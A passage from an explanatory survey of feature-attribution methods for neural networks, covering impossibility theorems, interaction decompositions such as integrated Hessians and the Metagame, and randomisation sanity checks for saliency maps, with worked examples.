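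They also propose three principles for a faithful attribution. It should cover almost the whole expansion, give no part of an effect to features outside that effect, and distribute each effect exactly once. Occlusion violates the third principle because it distributes the 4 twice. The Shapley value and integrated gradients satisfy all three but rank $x_1$ and $x_2$ in opposite orders, so the principles aren't enough to choose between the two methods.

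The principles also don't protect a user from the problem with $h$. Its effects at $(1,2)$ are 1 from $x_1$, 12 from $6x_1x_2$ and $-8$ from $-2x_1x_2^2$. The Shapley value of $x_2$ is $6-4=2$, and integrated gradients give it $6-16/3=2/3$. Both scores are positive, although a small increase in $x_2$ from 2 lowers the output.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that the problem with $h$ is general. They consider a user who wants to know how a model's output responds when one feature varies within $\delta$ of its current value. For example, a loan applicant might ask whether to raise or lower a figure on the application, or a hospital might ask whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a model's diagnosis at all.

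The theorem covers attribution methods with two properties. The first is completeness, now with a reference distribution $\mu$ that may contain many inputs:

$$\sum_j\phi_j=f(x)-\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}[f(X)].$$

The other is linearity, which has a narrow meaning here. If a model is a sum of one-feature functions, $f(x)=\sum_jf_j(x_j)$, then each feature must get the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. For such a model the two properties together leave no freedom:

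$$\phi_j=f_j(x_j)-\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}[f_j(X_j)].$$

Integrated gradients have both properties under mild smoothness conditions, and so does the usual version of SHAP, which draws replacement values without regard to the features that remain.

The theorem also requires the class of possible models to include functions that behave in the way under study near $x$ and follow straight lines further out. Moderately sized networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through, meet this condition. The reference must also include some values of the feature outside the neighbourhood, as a black image or a training set normally does.

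Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question as a hypothesis test. Suppose the user must decide whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases, and sees only the attribution. After seeing the scores $\phi$, the user answers "falls" with probability $p(\phi)$, which allows for coin tosses. Specificity is the lowest probability of a right answer among all the rising models, and sensitivity is the lowest among all the falling ones. The theorem states that

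$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le1.$$

Someone who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin scores 0.5 on each, which also sums to 1. In this sense, the user does no better than random guessing.

The proof constructs two models with the same score and opposite behaviour near the input. Each model has one feature, with an input value of 1 and a reference value of 0, and the neighbourhood runs from 0.8 to 1.2. One model is $f(x)=x$, which rises throughout. The other follows $1.5x$ up to 0.8 and then falls along $2-x$. Both give 0 at the reference and 1 at the input, so any complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both. The user must then answer "falls" with the same probability $p$ for each. Specificity can't exceed $1-p$ and sensitivity can't exceed $p$, so they sum to at most 1.

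Changing the outer line can produce any other score. If the line starts from 4 at the reference instead of 0, the score becomes $1-4=-3$, although nothing changes inside the neighbourhood. Linearity extends the construction to many features, because each feature's function can be set separately.

"No better than random guessing" means that a user who knows only that the model belongs to a rich class can't rule out the cases where the score misleads. It doesn't mean that SHAP picks the wrong direction half the time on the models people train. Sarpong and Commey summarise the theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. That is a different claim, because SHAP and integrated gradients do satisfy both of the requirements above, and the theorem limits what a user can infer from their scores.

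One result from Bilodeau and colleagues does concern averages. It considers the functions $ax^n-x$ at the input $x=1$, where the power $n\ge2$ is fixed and $a$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution. For suitable reference distributions, any complete and linear attribution differs in sign from the slope for between 25% and 50% of these functions. For example, if the function is $x^2-x$ and the reference distribution has a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.75, the slope at 1 is $+1$ but the attribution score is $(1-0.75)-1=-0.75$.

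Researchers have drawn inferences that the theorem shows to be unreliable. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the measured survival benefit. But a feature can also score zero when the model responds strongly to it.

### What happened on trained networks

A worst case might never arise in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary trained networks. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets, on subjects such as credit approval and the origin of wines, and three image datasets. For 20 test examples per network, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the outputs. From these they determined whether increasing the feature raised the output on average, and whether the output was unusually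 sensitive to the feature. They then checked how well the attributions predicted those answers at 40 thresholds.

SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks but failed on others. On images, every method was close to guessing. Integrated gradients generally did worse with a reference of zeros than with a reference of each feature's minimum.

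The tabular results seem more relevant to practice than the image results. For images, each feature was a single pixel, and people reading a heat map rarely want to know what an individual pixel does. Local methods also have an advantage because the questions concern small changes to the input. But a loan applicant's question concerns small changes too, and SHAP's poor results on tabular data can't be explained by models designed to make it fail.

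### Querying the model instead

Bilodeau and colleagues offer a blunt alternative, which is to change the feature and look at the output. Suppose the question is whether the output stays at zero throughout an interval of length $\delta$ or reaches at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere in it. Assume that the output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in the input. It then can't jump up to $\varepsilon$ and back within no distance at all, so a randomly placed query has a fair chance of landing where the output is above zero. With $n$ random queries, specificity is 1 and

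$$\text{sensitivity}=1-\Big(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n.$$

If $L=1$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, five queries give a sensitivity of 92%. The number of queries needed rises exponentially with the number of features that may change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90% requires roughly 20,000 queries.

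Complete and linear attributions still fail under the limit $L$, because the proof also works with models that satisfy it. The queries succeed because they test the region the question is about, while the attribution combines the model's behaviour in that region with its behaviour at the reference.

### What the theorem leaves standing

The theorem does not cover questions about the gap between an output and its reference, such as the gap in predicted risk that the credit method from the previous section divides into shares. It does apply once the applicant reads a share as advice on which way to move.

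The proof also does not cover gradients, SmoothGrad, LIME or occlusion, which lack at least one of the two properties, but this does not show that they work. For gradients, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for small enough changes, a test based on the gradient detects with perfect specificity and sensitivity whether the output is sensitive to a feature. How small the changes must be depends on the model.

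Simple model classes escape as well. If a user knows that the model is linear, its slopes at one point describe it everywhere. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, study how far this can be stretched. They start with the set of models that a user considers possible and keep those that match the known prediction at $x$. They then keep only those that would also produce the same explanation. The explanation is informative if this last step makes the set less complex, measured by how well its members can fit random labels:

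$$R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}})<R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}).$$

Here $R_n$, the Rademacher complexity, is how well the best-matching model in the set matches random labels of $+1$ and $-1$ on $n$ random inputs, on average. An "explanation" that only repeats the prediction is perfectly faithful but uninformative, because it rules out no models.

Günther and colleagues find the same pattern for several explainers.

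| Explanation | Informative if the model is known to be | Not informative if it may be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | a function whose slopes are limited and change slowly | any differentiable function, or a straight line with tiny wiggles |
| SHAP | a decision tree of limited depth | a decision tree of any depth, or a sum of one-feature trees of any depth |

A limit on the slopes isn't enough for gradients, because a tiny ripple on a straight line can make it slope in almost any direction at $x$ without changing the overall trend. The slope also has to change slowly, so that its value at $x$ holds for some distance around it.

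The last entry for SHAP is more surprising, because when a model is a sum of one-feature functions, SHAP returns exactly what each function contributes at $x$, relative to its average. But if those functions can have any shape, their contributions at $x$ give almost no information about how they behave elsewhere. Bilodeau and colleagues' counterexamples are also sums of one-feature functions, so additivity alone does not make SHAP reliable for questions about nearby inputs.

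Günther and colleagues conclude that explanations of single predictions are unsuitable for audits and high-risk uses unless the developer also vouches that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable for nearby inputs. I think the negative results support this demand for more information, but the positive results are less reassuring than the word "informative" suggests. A sum of 1,000 trees of depth 3 can be written as one tree of depth 3,000 at most, so SHAP is informative about it in the technical sense, but the proof uses at least $2^{3000}$ sample points. The definition requires only that the user learn something and doesn't measure how much, as Günther and colleagues acknowledge.

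Their condition for gradients fits some evidence from computer vision. Günther and colleagues note, citing Srinivas and colleagues among others, that the gradients of ordinary image classifiers often look like noise, while those of classifiers trained to withstand small disturbances often make sense to people. They also point to accurate image classifiers whose gradients change slowly, so the condition isn't confined to toy models. A sensible-looking heat map is evidence only that the explanation is plausible. The better reason to trust such a model's gradient is that a slowly changing gradient describes the model's behavior accurately further from the input.

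### A feature unrelated to the target

A linear model avoids all the difficulties so far, but its attributions can still mislead. Suppose a weighbridge records a loaded lorry's weight, $x_1$, and a register lists its empty weight, $x_2$. The target $y$ is the cargo's weight, so $x_1=y+x_2$. Suppose also that cargo weight doesn't depend on the lorry's empty weight, so $x_2$ alone is useless for predicting $y$.

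Let $s^2$ be the variance of the cargo and $t^2$ the variance of the empty weight. The best linear weights are

$$w=\begin{pmatrix}s^2+t^2&t^2\\t^2&t^2\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}s^2\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The zero in the column on the left-hand side of the result is the covariance between $x_2$ and the cargo. Yet $x_2$ gets a weight of $-1$, equal in magnitude to the weight of $x_1$, because the model uses it to subtract the lorry. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable, and Haufe, Wilming and colleagues have studied the problem it poses for explanations.

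Suppose the average lorry weighs 8 tonnes empty and carries 10, and one lorry weighs 12 empty and also carries 10. The model subtracts the empty weight $x_2$ from the loaded weight $x_1$ and gets $22-12=10$. With the average lorry as the reference, the Shapley value and integrated gradients both give $+4$ to $x_1$ and $-4$ to $x_2$. The empty weight therefore has a large negative score, even though it is unrelated to cargo and the cargo is exactly average.

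Covert and colleagues' preferred way of removing features shrinks the score but doesn't eliminate it. If the distributions are normal with $s^2=t^2$, the expected prediction given only $x_1=22$ is 12, because the cargo tends to be somewhat heavier when the total is heavy. The expected prediction is 10 given only $x_2$ or neither feature, so the Shapley values are $+1$ for $x_1$ and $-1$ for $x_2$.

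Whether this is a failure depends on what the attribution is meant to describe. The score of $-4$ describes the model correctly, because replacing this lorry's empty weight with the average raises the prediction from 10 to 14. An explainer that gave $x_2$ a zero would hide that an error in the register would corrupt the prediction. But the score is misleading as a description of the world. A medical researcher who used the same reasoning to look for signs of a disease could pick out a measurement that only corrects for noise in another one. Testing the model can't reveal that mistake, because the model does use the measurement. The researcher has to check in the data whether the measurement is associated with the disease.

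### Conditions that favour success

Weak interactions limit how far methods can disagree. If we shrink the product term of the small function to a tenth, so that $f=x_1+0.1x_1x_2^2$, the interaction effect at $(1,2)$ falls from 4 to 0.4. The Shapley values are then 1.2 and 0.2, integrated gradients give about 1.13 and 0.27, and occlusion gives 1.4 and 0.4. All three rank $x_1$ first. According to Deng and colleagues, these methods differ only in how they allocate the interaction, so no two can differ by more than 0.4 on either feature.

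In a fully additive model, complete and linear scores also have a definite meaning: each is the feature's contribution minus its average over the reference. A single score still gives no direction, but two scores can, because if only feature $j$ changes between two inputs, the difference between its scores equals the change in the output. This holds approximately in a nearly additive model. Running the model on both inputs gives the same number with less computation, so the scores are more useful for comparing contributions than for finding directions.

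A gradient describes a function near one input, so that neighbourhood has to match the user's question. A limit on how fast the slope changes shows how far from the input the gradient still gives the right direction. If the slope in one feature is $s$ and changes by at most $\beta$ per unit, its sign can't flip within a distance of $|s|/\beta$, which lets a user apply Günther and colleagues' condition. For $h$ at $(1,2)$, the slope in $x_2$ is $-2$ and changes by 4 per unit, so the gradient gives the right direction for moves of up to 0.5, and a user who plans to lower $x_2$ by 1 needs a different test.

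A defined task makes that test possible. The question "How important is $x_2$?" has no single answer for $h$, but "What happens to the output if $x_2$ falls from 2 to 1?" can be answered by running the model at both values. The output is 5 each time. It rises to 5.5 in between, so a user who also cares about intermediate values has to run the model at those too.

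## Applying one attribution method to the output of another

An attribution score is computed from an input, just as a model's output is, so an attribution method can explain the score too. For example, integrated gradients give $x_1$ a score of 7/3 for the function $f=x_1+x_1x_2^2$ at $(1,2)$. We can then ask how much of the 7/3 is there only because of $x_2$.

### Using the same method twice

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2021), in *Explaining Explanations*, apply integrated gradients to their own output. The score of feature $i$ changes smoothly as the input changes, so it can take the place of the model in a second calculation:

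$$\Gamma_{i,j}(x)=\phi_j(\phi_i)(x).$$

They call the method integrated Hessians, after the Hessian, the table of a function's second derivatives. For two different features and a reference input $x'$, the formula becomes

$$\Gamma_{i,j}=(x_i-x_i')(x_j-x_j')\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1\alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 f\big(x'+\alpha\beta(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,d\alpha\,d\beta.$$

The second derivative measures how the slope with respect to one feature changes as the other feature changes. When $i=j$, the formula has an extra term with a first derivative. Janizek and colleagues interpret $\Gamma_{i,i}$ as the feature's main effect, which is the part of its score that remains after subtracting its interactions with other features.

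The motivating example for integrated Hessians is a network whose output is high when exactly one of two features is on. When both are on, the output returns to its reference value, and integrated gradients give each feature a score of zero, just as when both are off. Integrated Hessians distinguish the two cases by showing that, with both features on, each zero is the sum of two large effects: $+5.48$ from the feature by itself and $-5.48$ from its interaction with the other.

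On the small function, however, the main effects are wrong. The integrated-gradients score of $x_2$ is $\tfrac23x_1x_2^2$, or 8/3 at $(1,2)$. The second pass divides this score in the same proportions as the first divided the interaction, with a third for $x_1$ and two thirds for $x_2$, so the "main effect" of $x_2$ is 16/9. But $x_2$ has no effect by itself, since the output is zero whenever $x_1$ is zero, so the 16/9 comes from the interaction. For the same reason, the main effect of $x_1$ is given as 13/9, although $x_1$ contributes only 1 without $x_2$.

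The leak occurs because the second pass moves $x_2$ from its reference value along with $x_1$, and attributes part of the change to $x_2$. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives the general rule. If a product contains feature $i$ to the power $m_i$, and its powers sum to $M$, integrated Hessians assign $m_i^2/M^2$ of it to feature $i$ alone and $2m_im_j/M^2$ to the pair $i$ and $j$. The interaction of 4 in the small function therefore splits into 1/9 for $x_1$ alone, 4/9 for $x_2$ alone and only 4/9 for the pair. Applying the Shapley value twice (a serial Shapley value) causes a similar leak. One remedy the paper proposes is to set aside all single-feature and pair effects first, and use integrated Hessians only to divide what remains.

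The leak can matter less for ranking interactions than for measuring what a feature does by itself. Janizek and colleagues simulated data in which the answer was a sum of 20 pairwise interactions among ten features, and integrated Hessians found the largest interactions about as well as two much slower Shapley-based methods. A leak need not harm such a ranking. If every interaction is a simple product $x_ix_j$, each pair loses exactly half of its effect, so the order stays the same.

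### The Metagame

Baniecki and colleagues avoid the leak by keeping the feature under study fixed. Their Metagame treats the attribution of one feature as a cooperative game among all the others:

1. Choose a target feature $i$ and leave it at its actual value throughout.
2. For any set $S$ of other features, compute the attribution of $i$ when only $i$ and the features in $S$ are present and the rest are at their reference values. Call this $\nu_i(S)$.
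3. Take $\nu_i(\emptyset)$, the attribution of $i$ with every other feature absent, as the individual effect, $\varphi_{i\to i}$.
4. Compute the Shapley value of each of the other features, with $\nu_i$ in place of the model's output.

Baniecki and colleagues call the result for feature $j$ the meta-attribution of $j$ to $i$:

$$\varphi_{j\to i}=\sum_{S\subseteq\{1,\dots,d\}\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{1}{(d-1)\binom{d-2}{|S|}}\big[\nu_i(S\cup\{j\})-\nu_i(S)\big].$$

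The proof that the parts sum to the original attribution is short. If the other features are added in any one order, the steps lead from the individual effect to the full attribution $\phi_i$, so the changes along the way sum to $\phi_i-\varphi_{i\to i}$. Averaging over orders doesn't alter that total. Hence

$$\phi_i=\varphi_{i\to i}+\sum_{j\ne i}\varphi_{j\to i}.$$

With two features, each game has a single player, so there is only one order. Integrated gradients give $x_1$ a score of 7/3 when both features are present. With $x_2$ set to zero, the function is just $x_1$ and the score is 1, which is the individual effect of $x_1$. The meta-attribution of $x_2$ to $x_1$ is the difference, $7/3-1=4/3$. The table compares the results with those of the serial methods.

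| Method | $x_1$ alone | From $x_2$ to $x_1$ | Score of $x_1$ | $x_2$ alone | From $x_1$ to $x_2$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 13/9 | 8/9 | 7/3 | 16/9 | 8/9 | 8/3 |
| Shapley value applied twice | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Metagame, integrated gradients | 1 | 4/3 | 7/3 | 0 | 8/3 | 8/3 |
| Metagame, Shapley value | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Metagame, gradient times input | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

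All three Metagame rows correctly assign 1 to $x_1$ alone and 0 to $x_2$ alone. The last row also shows that gradient times input counts the interaction of 4 three times in total, which the scores 5 and 8 alone don't show.

Baniecki and colleagues prove that the two directions of the Metagame's Shapley version sum to an existing measure, the Shapley–Taylor interaction index. They also prove that the integrated-gradients version sums to another existing measure, Sum of Powers, which Lundstrom and Razaviyayn had proposed. The Metagame is more useful for explainers that had no interaction measure of their own, such as those that pass scores back through a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

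### Experiments on language models

Baniecki and colleagues first trained a 760-parameter transformer to add and subtract integers from $-9$ to 9. They explained its outputs with AttnLRP, which passes relevance back from the output through the layers. In an example that subtracts $-5$, AttnLRP gave the minus sign and the $-5$ scores of opposite sign. The meta-attribution of the minus sign to the $-5$ was $+5.38$, which fits the arithmetic because subtracting $-5$ raises the result. Integrated Hessians also gave the minus sign an effect of its own, although a minus sign should contribute nothing until a number follows it.

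They then applied the same explainer to eight versions of Google's Gemma 3, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, on 21 prompts. For each prompt, they averaged the attributions over an answer of up to 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). One prompt asked the model to classify a radiology report that found no "pulmonary embolism". Including "embolism" raised the attribution of "pulmonary", but including "pulmonary" lowered the attribution of "embolism". An undirected interaction score would merge these two effects into one number.

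To quantify such examples, Baniecki and colleagues marked the pairs of tokens in each prompt that a person would expect to interact. They then measured recall, the share of marked pairs that appear near the top of a ranking of all pairs, and found no significant differences between model sizes. Recall is a poor basis for comparing explainers here. To rank pairs by ordinary AttnLRP, they added the two tokens' scores and dropped the sign, so a pair with scores of $+5$ and $-5$ ranks last. They chose this deliberately, because a first-order method misses interactions when the scores cancel, but it puts the baseline at a disadvantage. The marked pairs also reflect human expectations about the language, so high recall mainly indicates plausibility. They describe the analysis as a qualitative showcase of a few prompts.

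### Experiments on images

The best-controlled experiment uses vision-language encoders such as CLIP, which score how well a text matches an image. Its test is a pointing game from *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025). Each image is a grid of four photographs, such as a fish, a koala, a balloon and a laptop, and the text names one to four of the objects. The score is the share of the explanation's interaction strength that links each word to the right photograph. A random explanation scores 0.25. The Metagame paper uses ten sets of objects, with 50 grids for each combination of set and number of named objects. The table gives the results for CLIP.

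| Explainer | 1 object | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention map | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Attention map with Metagame | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Grad-ECLIP (gradient-based map) | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Grad-ECLIP with Metagame | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| FIxLIP (interactions from masked inputs) | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| exCLIP (interactions from gradients) | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

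The large increase from 0.25 to 0.90 is not very informative. An ordinary heat map gives each patch of the image one score for the whole text, so it can't link different words to different photographs. When the text names all four objects, such a map gets 0.25 however good it is.

Two other comparisons are fairer. With a single object, an ordinary map can do the task, and the Metagame still raises the scores from 0.77 to 0.84 and from 0.71 to 0.76. With four objects, the fair comparison is with other methods that measure interactions. The best Metagame version scores 0.90, while they score 0.86 and 0.79. On MetaCLIP-2, a larger encoder, however, the attention map improves only from 0.84 to 0.85 with one object, and the Metagame version ties with exCLIP at 0.86 with four.

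The third application is to FLUX.1, a model that generates images from text. The existing explainer ConceptAttention produces a heat map for each concept on a list, such as "cat" or "sofa". The concepts compete for each image patch, so the map for "cat" depends on what else is on the list. Baniecki and colleagues use the Shapley value to average the map over subsets of the list, then compare the results with human-drawn outlines of the objects. In photographs with several objects, the share of object pixels labelled correctly rose from 61% to 80% on the Pascal VOC dataset and from 57% to 71% on MS COCO. Mean average precision, which doesn't depend on the cutoff between object and background, rose much less, from 0.622 to 0.663 on Pascal VOC and from 0.423 to 0.439 on MS COCO.

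Part of the improvement may come from a change in the order in which ConceptAttention averages and normalises its scores, made to save computation. The main comparison doesn't separate the effect of this change from that of the Shapley averaging. The averaged map is also a new explanation rather than a decomposition of the old one. It is useful because it locates objects better, but a map can match an object's outline without describing how the generator works.

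### A correct sum for a wrong attribution

The proof that the parts sum to the attribution does not assume that the attribution is faithful. Suppose a worthless explainer gives every word a score equal to the number of words in the text. The Metagame still decomposes each score exactly, with each word having an individual effect of 1 and receiving 1 from every other word. This correctly shows that the scores depend on the length of the text, so a user could spot the fault from the decomposition. The exact sum would not help the user spot it, because the parts would also sum exactly for a faithful explainer.

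Decomposition also doesn't fix a blind spot in the original method. The Shapley value does not distinguish $f$ from the function $h$ in the previous section, and neither do its meta-attributions, since $x_2$ adds 2 to the score of $x_1$ in both.

The second layer also adds assumptions. Gradient times input needs no reference input, but the Metagame needs one to remove the other features. If removing $x_2$ means setting it to 1 instead of 0, the score of $x_1$ in the small function is still 5, but it splits into 2 from $x_1$ alone and 3 from $x_2$, instead of 1 and 4. The "individual effect" therefore depends on both the model and the chosen reference. In the pointing game, changing how words were removed moved the scores by at most 0.05, so the averages were fairly stable, but individual explanations may still have changed.

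The Shapley value also brings in a rule for sharing credit. Take $x_1x_2x_3^2$ at $(1,1,2)$, where the output is 4. Integrated gradients give $x_1$ and $x_2$ a score of 1 each, and $x_3$ a score of 2 because it is squared. The score of $x_1$ vanishes if either of the other features is absent, so the Metagame credits each of them with 1/2. If integrated gradients were used for this step instead, with $x_1$ held fixed, they would credit $x_2$ with 1/3 and $x_3$ with 2/3. Both answers sum to 1 and neither leaks. Baniecki and colleagues accept that other rules would work. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that a single best method exists, since different sets of reasonable requirements lead to different methods.

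Finally, the individual effect of a word is its attribution in a prompt with every other word removed, which is unlike an ordinary prompt. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues warn that heavily masked images become unrecognisable and heavily masked captions ambiguous, and they designed FIxLIP so that users can give such inputs less weight. The Shapley value in the Metagame gives nearly empty prompts as much total weight as nearly complete ones. An odd meta-attribution may therefore reflect how the explainer behaves on strange inputs. To learn whether "pulmonary" affects Gemma's output differently when "embolism" is present, a researcher has to change the words and measure Gemma's output rather than AttnLRP's.

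### Computational cost

Calculating an exact Metagame for one target among $d$ features requires computing the attribution on $2^{d-1}$ altered inputs, which is 512 for ten features and over 500,000 for twenty. Baniecki and colleagues recommend exact calculation only below about twenty features. For longer prompts they estimate the meta-attributions from a sample of $32(d-1)$ subsets, or 1,568 for a prompt of 50 tokens. Their image experiments needed less computation because the players were a few words or concepts, and for FLUX.1 they could reuse the results of a single run of the model. The reported experiments took about 15 days on a cluster with eight H100 processors, and Baniecki and colleagues estimate that preliminary and failed runs took as long again.

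Methods based on second derivatives avoid the subsets but have other drawbacks. Janizek and colleagues usually needed 50 to 300 sample points to approximate the integrals. Their method also fails on networks built from ReLU units, whose second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, so Janizek and colleagues replace the units with a smooth approximation and explain a slightly different model. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), which uses second derivatives to explain language models, reports a running time about 1.4 times that of ordinary methods. A simplified calculation cut the time by 27% and lowered a faithfulness score only from 0.61 to 0.59.

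Computing meta-attributions faster doesn't reduce how many there are to read. An image of 196 patches with a text of 30 tokens has 226 ordinary scores and 25,425 pairs, and meta-attributions give every pair two numbers. A user can realistically inspect only a few of them, so it helps to start with one score that looks wrong and decompose it.

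## Comparing explanations of trained and randomised models

Changing the model and recomputing the scores is a simpler way to detect the worthless explainer from the previous section, which only counts the words in the text. Its scores stay the same, so they can't reflect anything this particular model learned.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, built two tests on this idea. (A saliency map is an attribution drawn as a heat map.)

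### Random weights and shuffled labels

The weight test starts with a trained image classifier and its heat map for one image. The tester replaces the weights of the top layer (nearest the output) with random numbers and computes the heat map again. The tester then repeats this with each lower layer in turn, until all the trained weights have been replaced. A variant randomises one layer at a time and leaves the rest intact.

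In the label test, the tester shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a second network on them. Large networks can memorise the shuffled labels. Adebayo and colleagues' networks gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of the training images but did no better than guessing on new images. The tester then compares the second network's heat maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

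Adebayo and colleagues ran the weight test on Inception v3, a large network that classifies photographs, and both tests on small networks that classify images of handwritten digits or clothing. One of their similarity measures was rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels identically and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

| Explainer | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
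| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | Signs change, outline of the object remains | Signs change, outline remains |
| Guided backpropagation | No change | Some change, but the map still covers most of the digit |

(Grad-CAM makes a coarse map from the last convolutional layer, weighting its activations by their gradients. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through each ReLU unit.)

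Guided backpropagation gave the same map whether the weights were learned or random, so it can't help debug a network in this setting. Nie and colleagues had found mathematically that the method partly reconstructs the input image under certain conditions.

### Why an edge detector can look like an explanation

An edge detector marks sharp changes of brightness in an image without using a model. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with the heat maps and found them strikingly similar. The closest matches came from guided backpropagation and its variants, the methods that failed the weight test.

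A very small network shows how this can happen. It slides one $3\times3$ filter $w$ over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. Away from the border, the gradient at pixel $(i,j)$ is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}}=\sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1}a_{i+k,\,j+l}\,w_{kl},$$

where $a$ is 1 where the ReLU is on and 0 where it is off. The score depends on only nine on/off values, so it can take at most 512 different values. In a patch of even brightness, all nine are on or all nine are off, and every pixel gets the same score. The scores vary only where the brightness does, which is at the edges. None of this requires $w$ to be learned. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that deeper networks may behave similarly, but they don't prove it.

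Gradient times input resembles the image for a more obvious reason. The background pixels of a digit image are zero, so their scores are zero whatever the weights are. Two networks with unrelated weights will therefore both produce maps in the shape of the digit.

The bird in one of Adebayo and colleagues' photographs remained recognisable in the integrated-gradients map after they randomised several blocks of the network. A person who sees an object outlined in a map like this may conclude that the network relied on the object.

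### The dispute over signs and tasks

An earlier workshop paper, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues' *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), had reported that random networks produce explanations much like those of trained ones. In a note on that paper, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) defended integrated gradients, a method they had helped to invent. Integrated gradients pass the test if the comparison keeps the signs of the scores. Sundararajan and Taly also printed the sum of the scores under each map. Because of completeness, this sum follows the network's output as the weights change, but rescaling a heat map to a fixed range hides the sum.

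The later paper reports the rank correlation for integrated gradients both with and without the signs of the scores. With signs, it falls to zero almost as soon as the top layers are randomised, but without them it stays high. The signed result is the relevant one for the scores themselves, since positive and negative scores indicate opposite effects on the output. The unsigned result matters to anyone who views the scores as a picture, because the picture may look similar even after the model is randomised.

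Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to the choice of images. In an ordinary photograph of a bird, the trained network probably uses the bird, which also contains most of the edges. The maps of a trained and a random network may then look alike even if the explainer is sensitive to the weights. Yona and Greenfeld therefore built images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. For example, one network learned to name the digit in the image and another to name the shape.

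On these tasks, the maps highlighted the object that determined the label and differed visibly from those of a random network. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed. Guided backpropagation's maps must therefore depend on the weights in at least some cases, although showing which of two objects determines the label is a fairly modest achievement.

### Noise scores best

The most damaging criticism is of using these tests to rank explainers. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found that guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes scores back from the output through the layers, did badly on the weight test. But when the researchers blurred the highest-scoring patches of 1,000 photographs and measured how much the network's confidence fell, both methods clearly beat gradients,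 gradient times input and integrated gradients.

Part of the reason lies in the similarity measure. Adebayo and colleagues also used the structural similarity index, which compares two maps $A$ and $B$ patch by patch and contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C}.$$

Here $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. A low value counts in the explainer's favour because it means the map changed. If both variances are 1 and $C$ is 0.01, two maps with a covariance of 0.5 give about 0.50, while two maps of unrelated noise give 0.005. Binder and colleagues prove that, as long as the covariance isn't negative, the expected value is lowest when the covariance is zero. An explainer that returns random noise therefore gets the best possible score. Ordinary gradients are noisy, which would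 help them on this test for the wrong reason.

The other part of the reason is that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network unchanged. Write the model as $f(x)=g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the part with learned weights and $g$ is the part with random ones. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to a pixel, neither does $f$, whatever $g$ is. A faithful explainer must give that pixel a score near zero both before and after randomisation, which makes the two maps alike.

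Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose one group of units is ten times as active as another of the same size, and both feed into a unit with random weights. If the strong group's contribution is positive, the chance that the weak group contributes more is only about 3%. Skip connections preserve even more, because they carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer near the top of a network with skip connections, its scores for 1,000 classes stayed strongly correlated with the original ones, so a correct explanation should hardly have changed either.

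They conclude that the weight test can show whether randomisation affects an explanation but can't rank two explainers that both pass. Hedström and colleagues later proposed two changes to the test. The first reduces the effect of noise by averaging the explanation over many noisy copies of the input before the comparison. The second randomises the whole network and measures how much more complex the explanation becomes, so it doesn't need a similarity measure. An explanation that is pure noise shows no increase because it is equally complex before and after.

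In *FedXCrop*, Saini and Manikandan (2026) ran the weight test on a classifier that identifies crop diseases from leaf photographs with 99.4% accuracy. The table gives rank correlations between the maps before and after randomisation.

| Random part of the network | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Top layer | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Top layer and last block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
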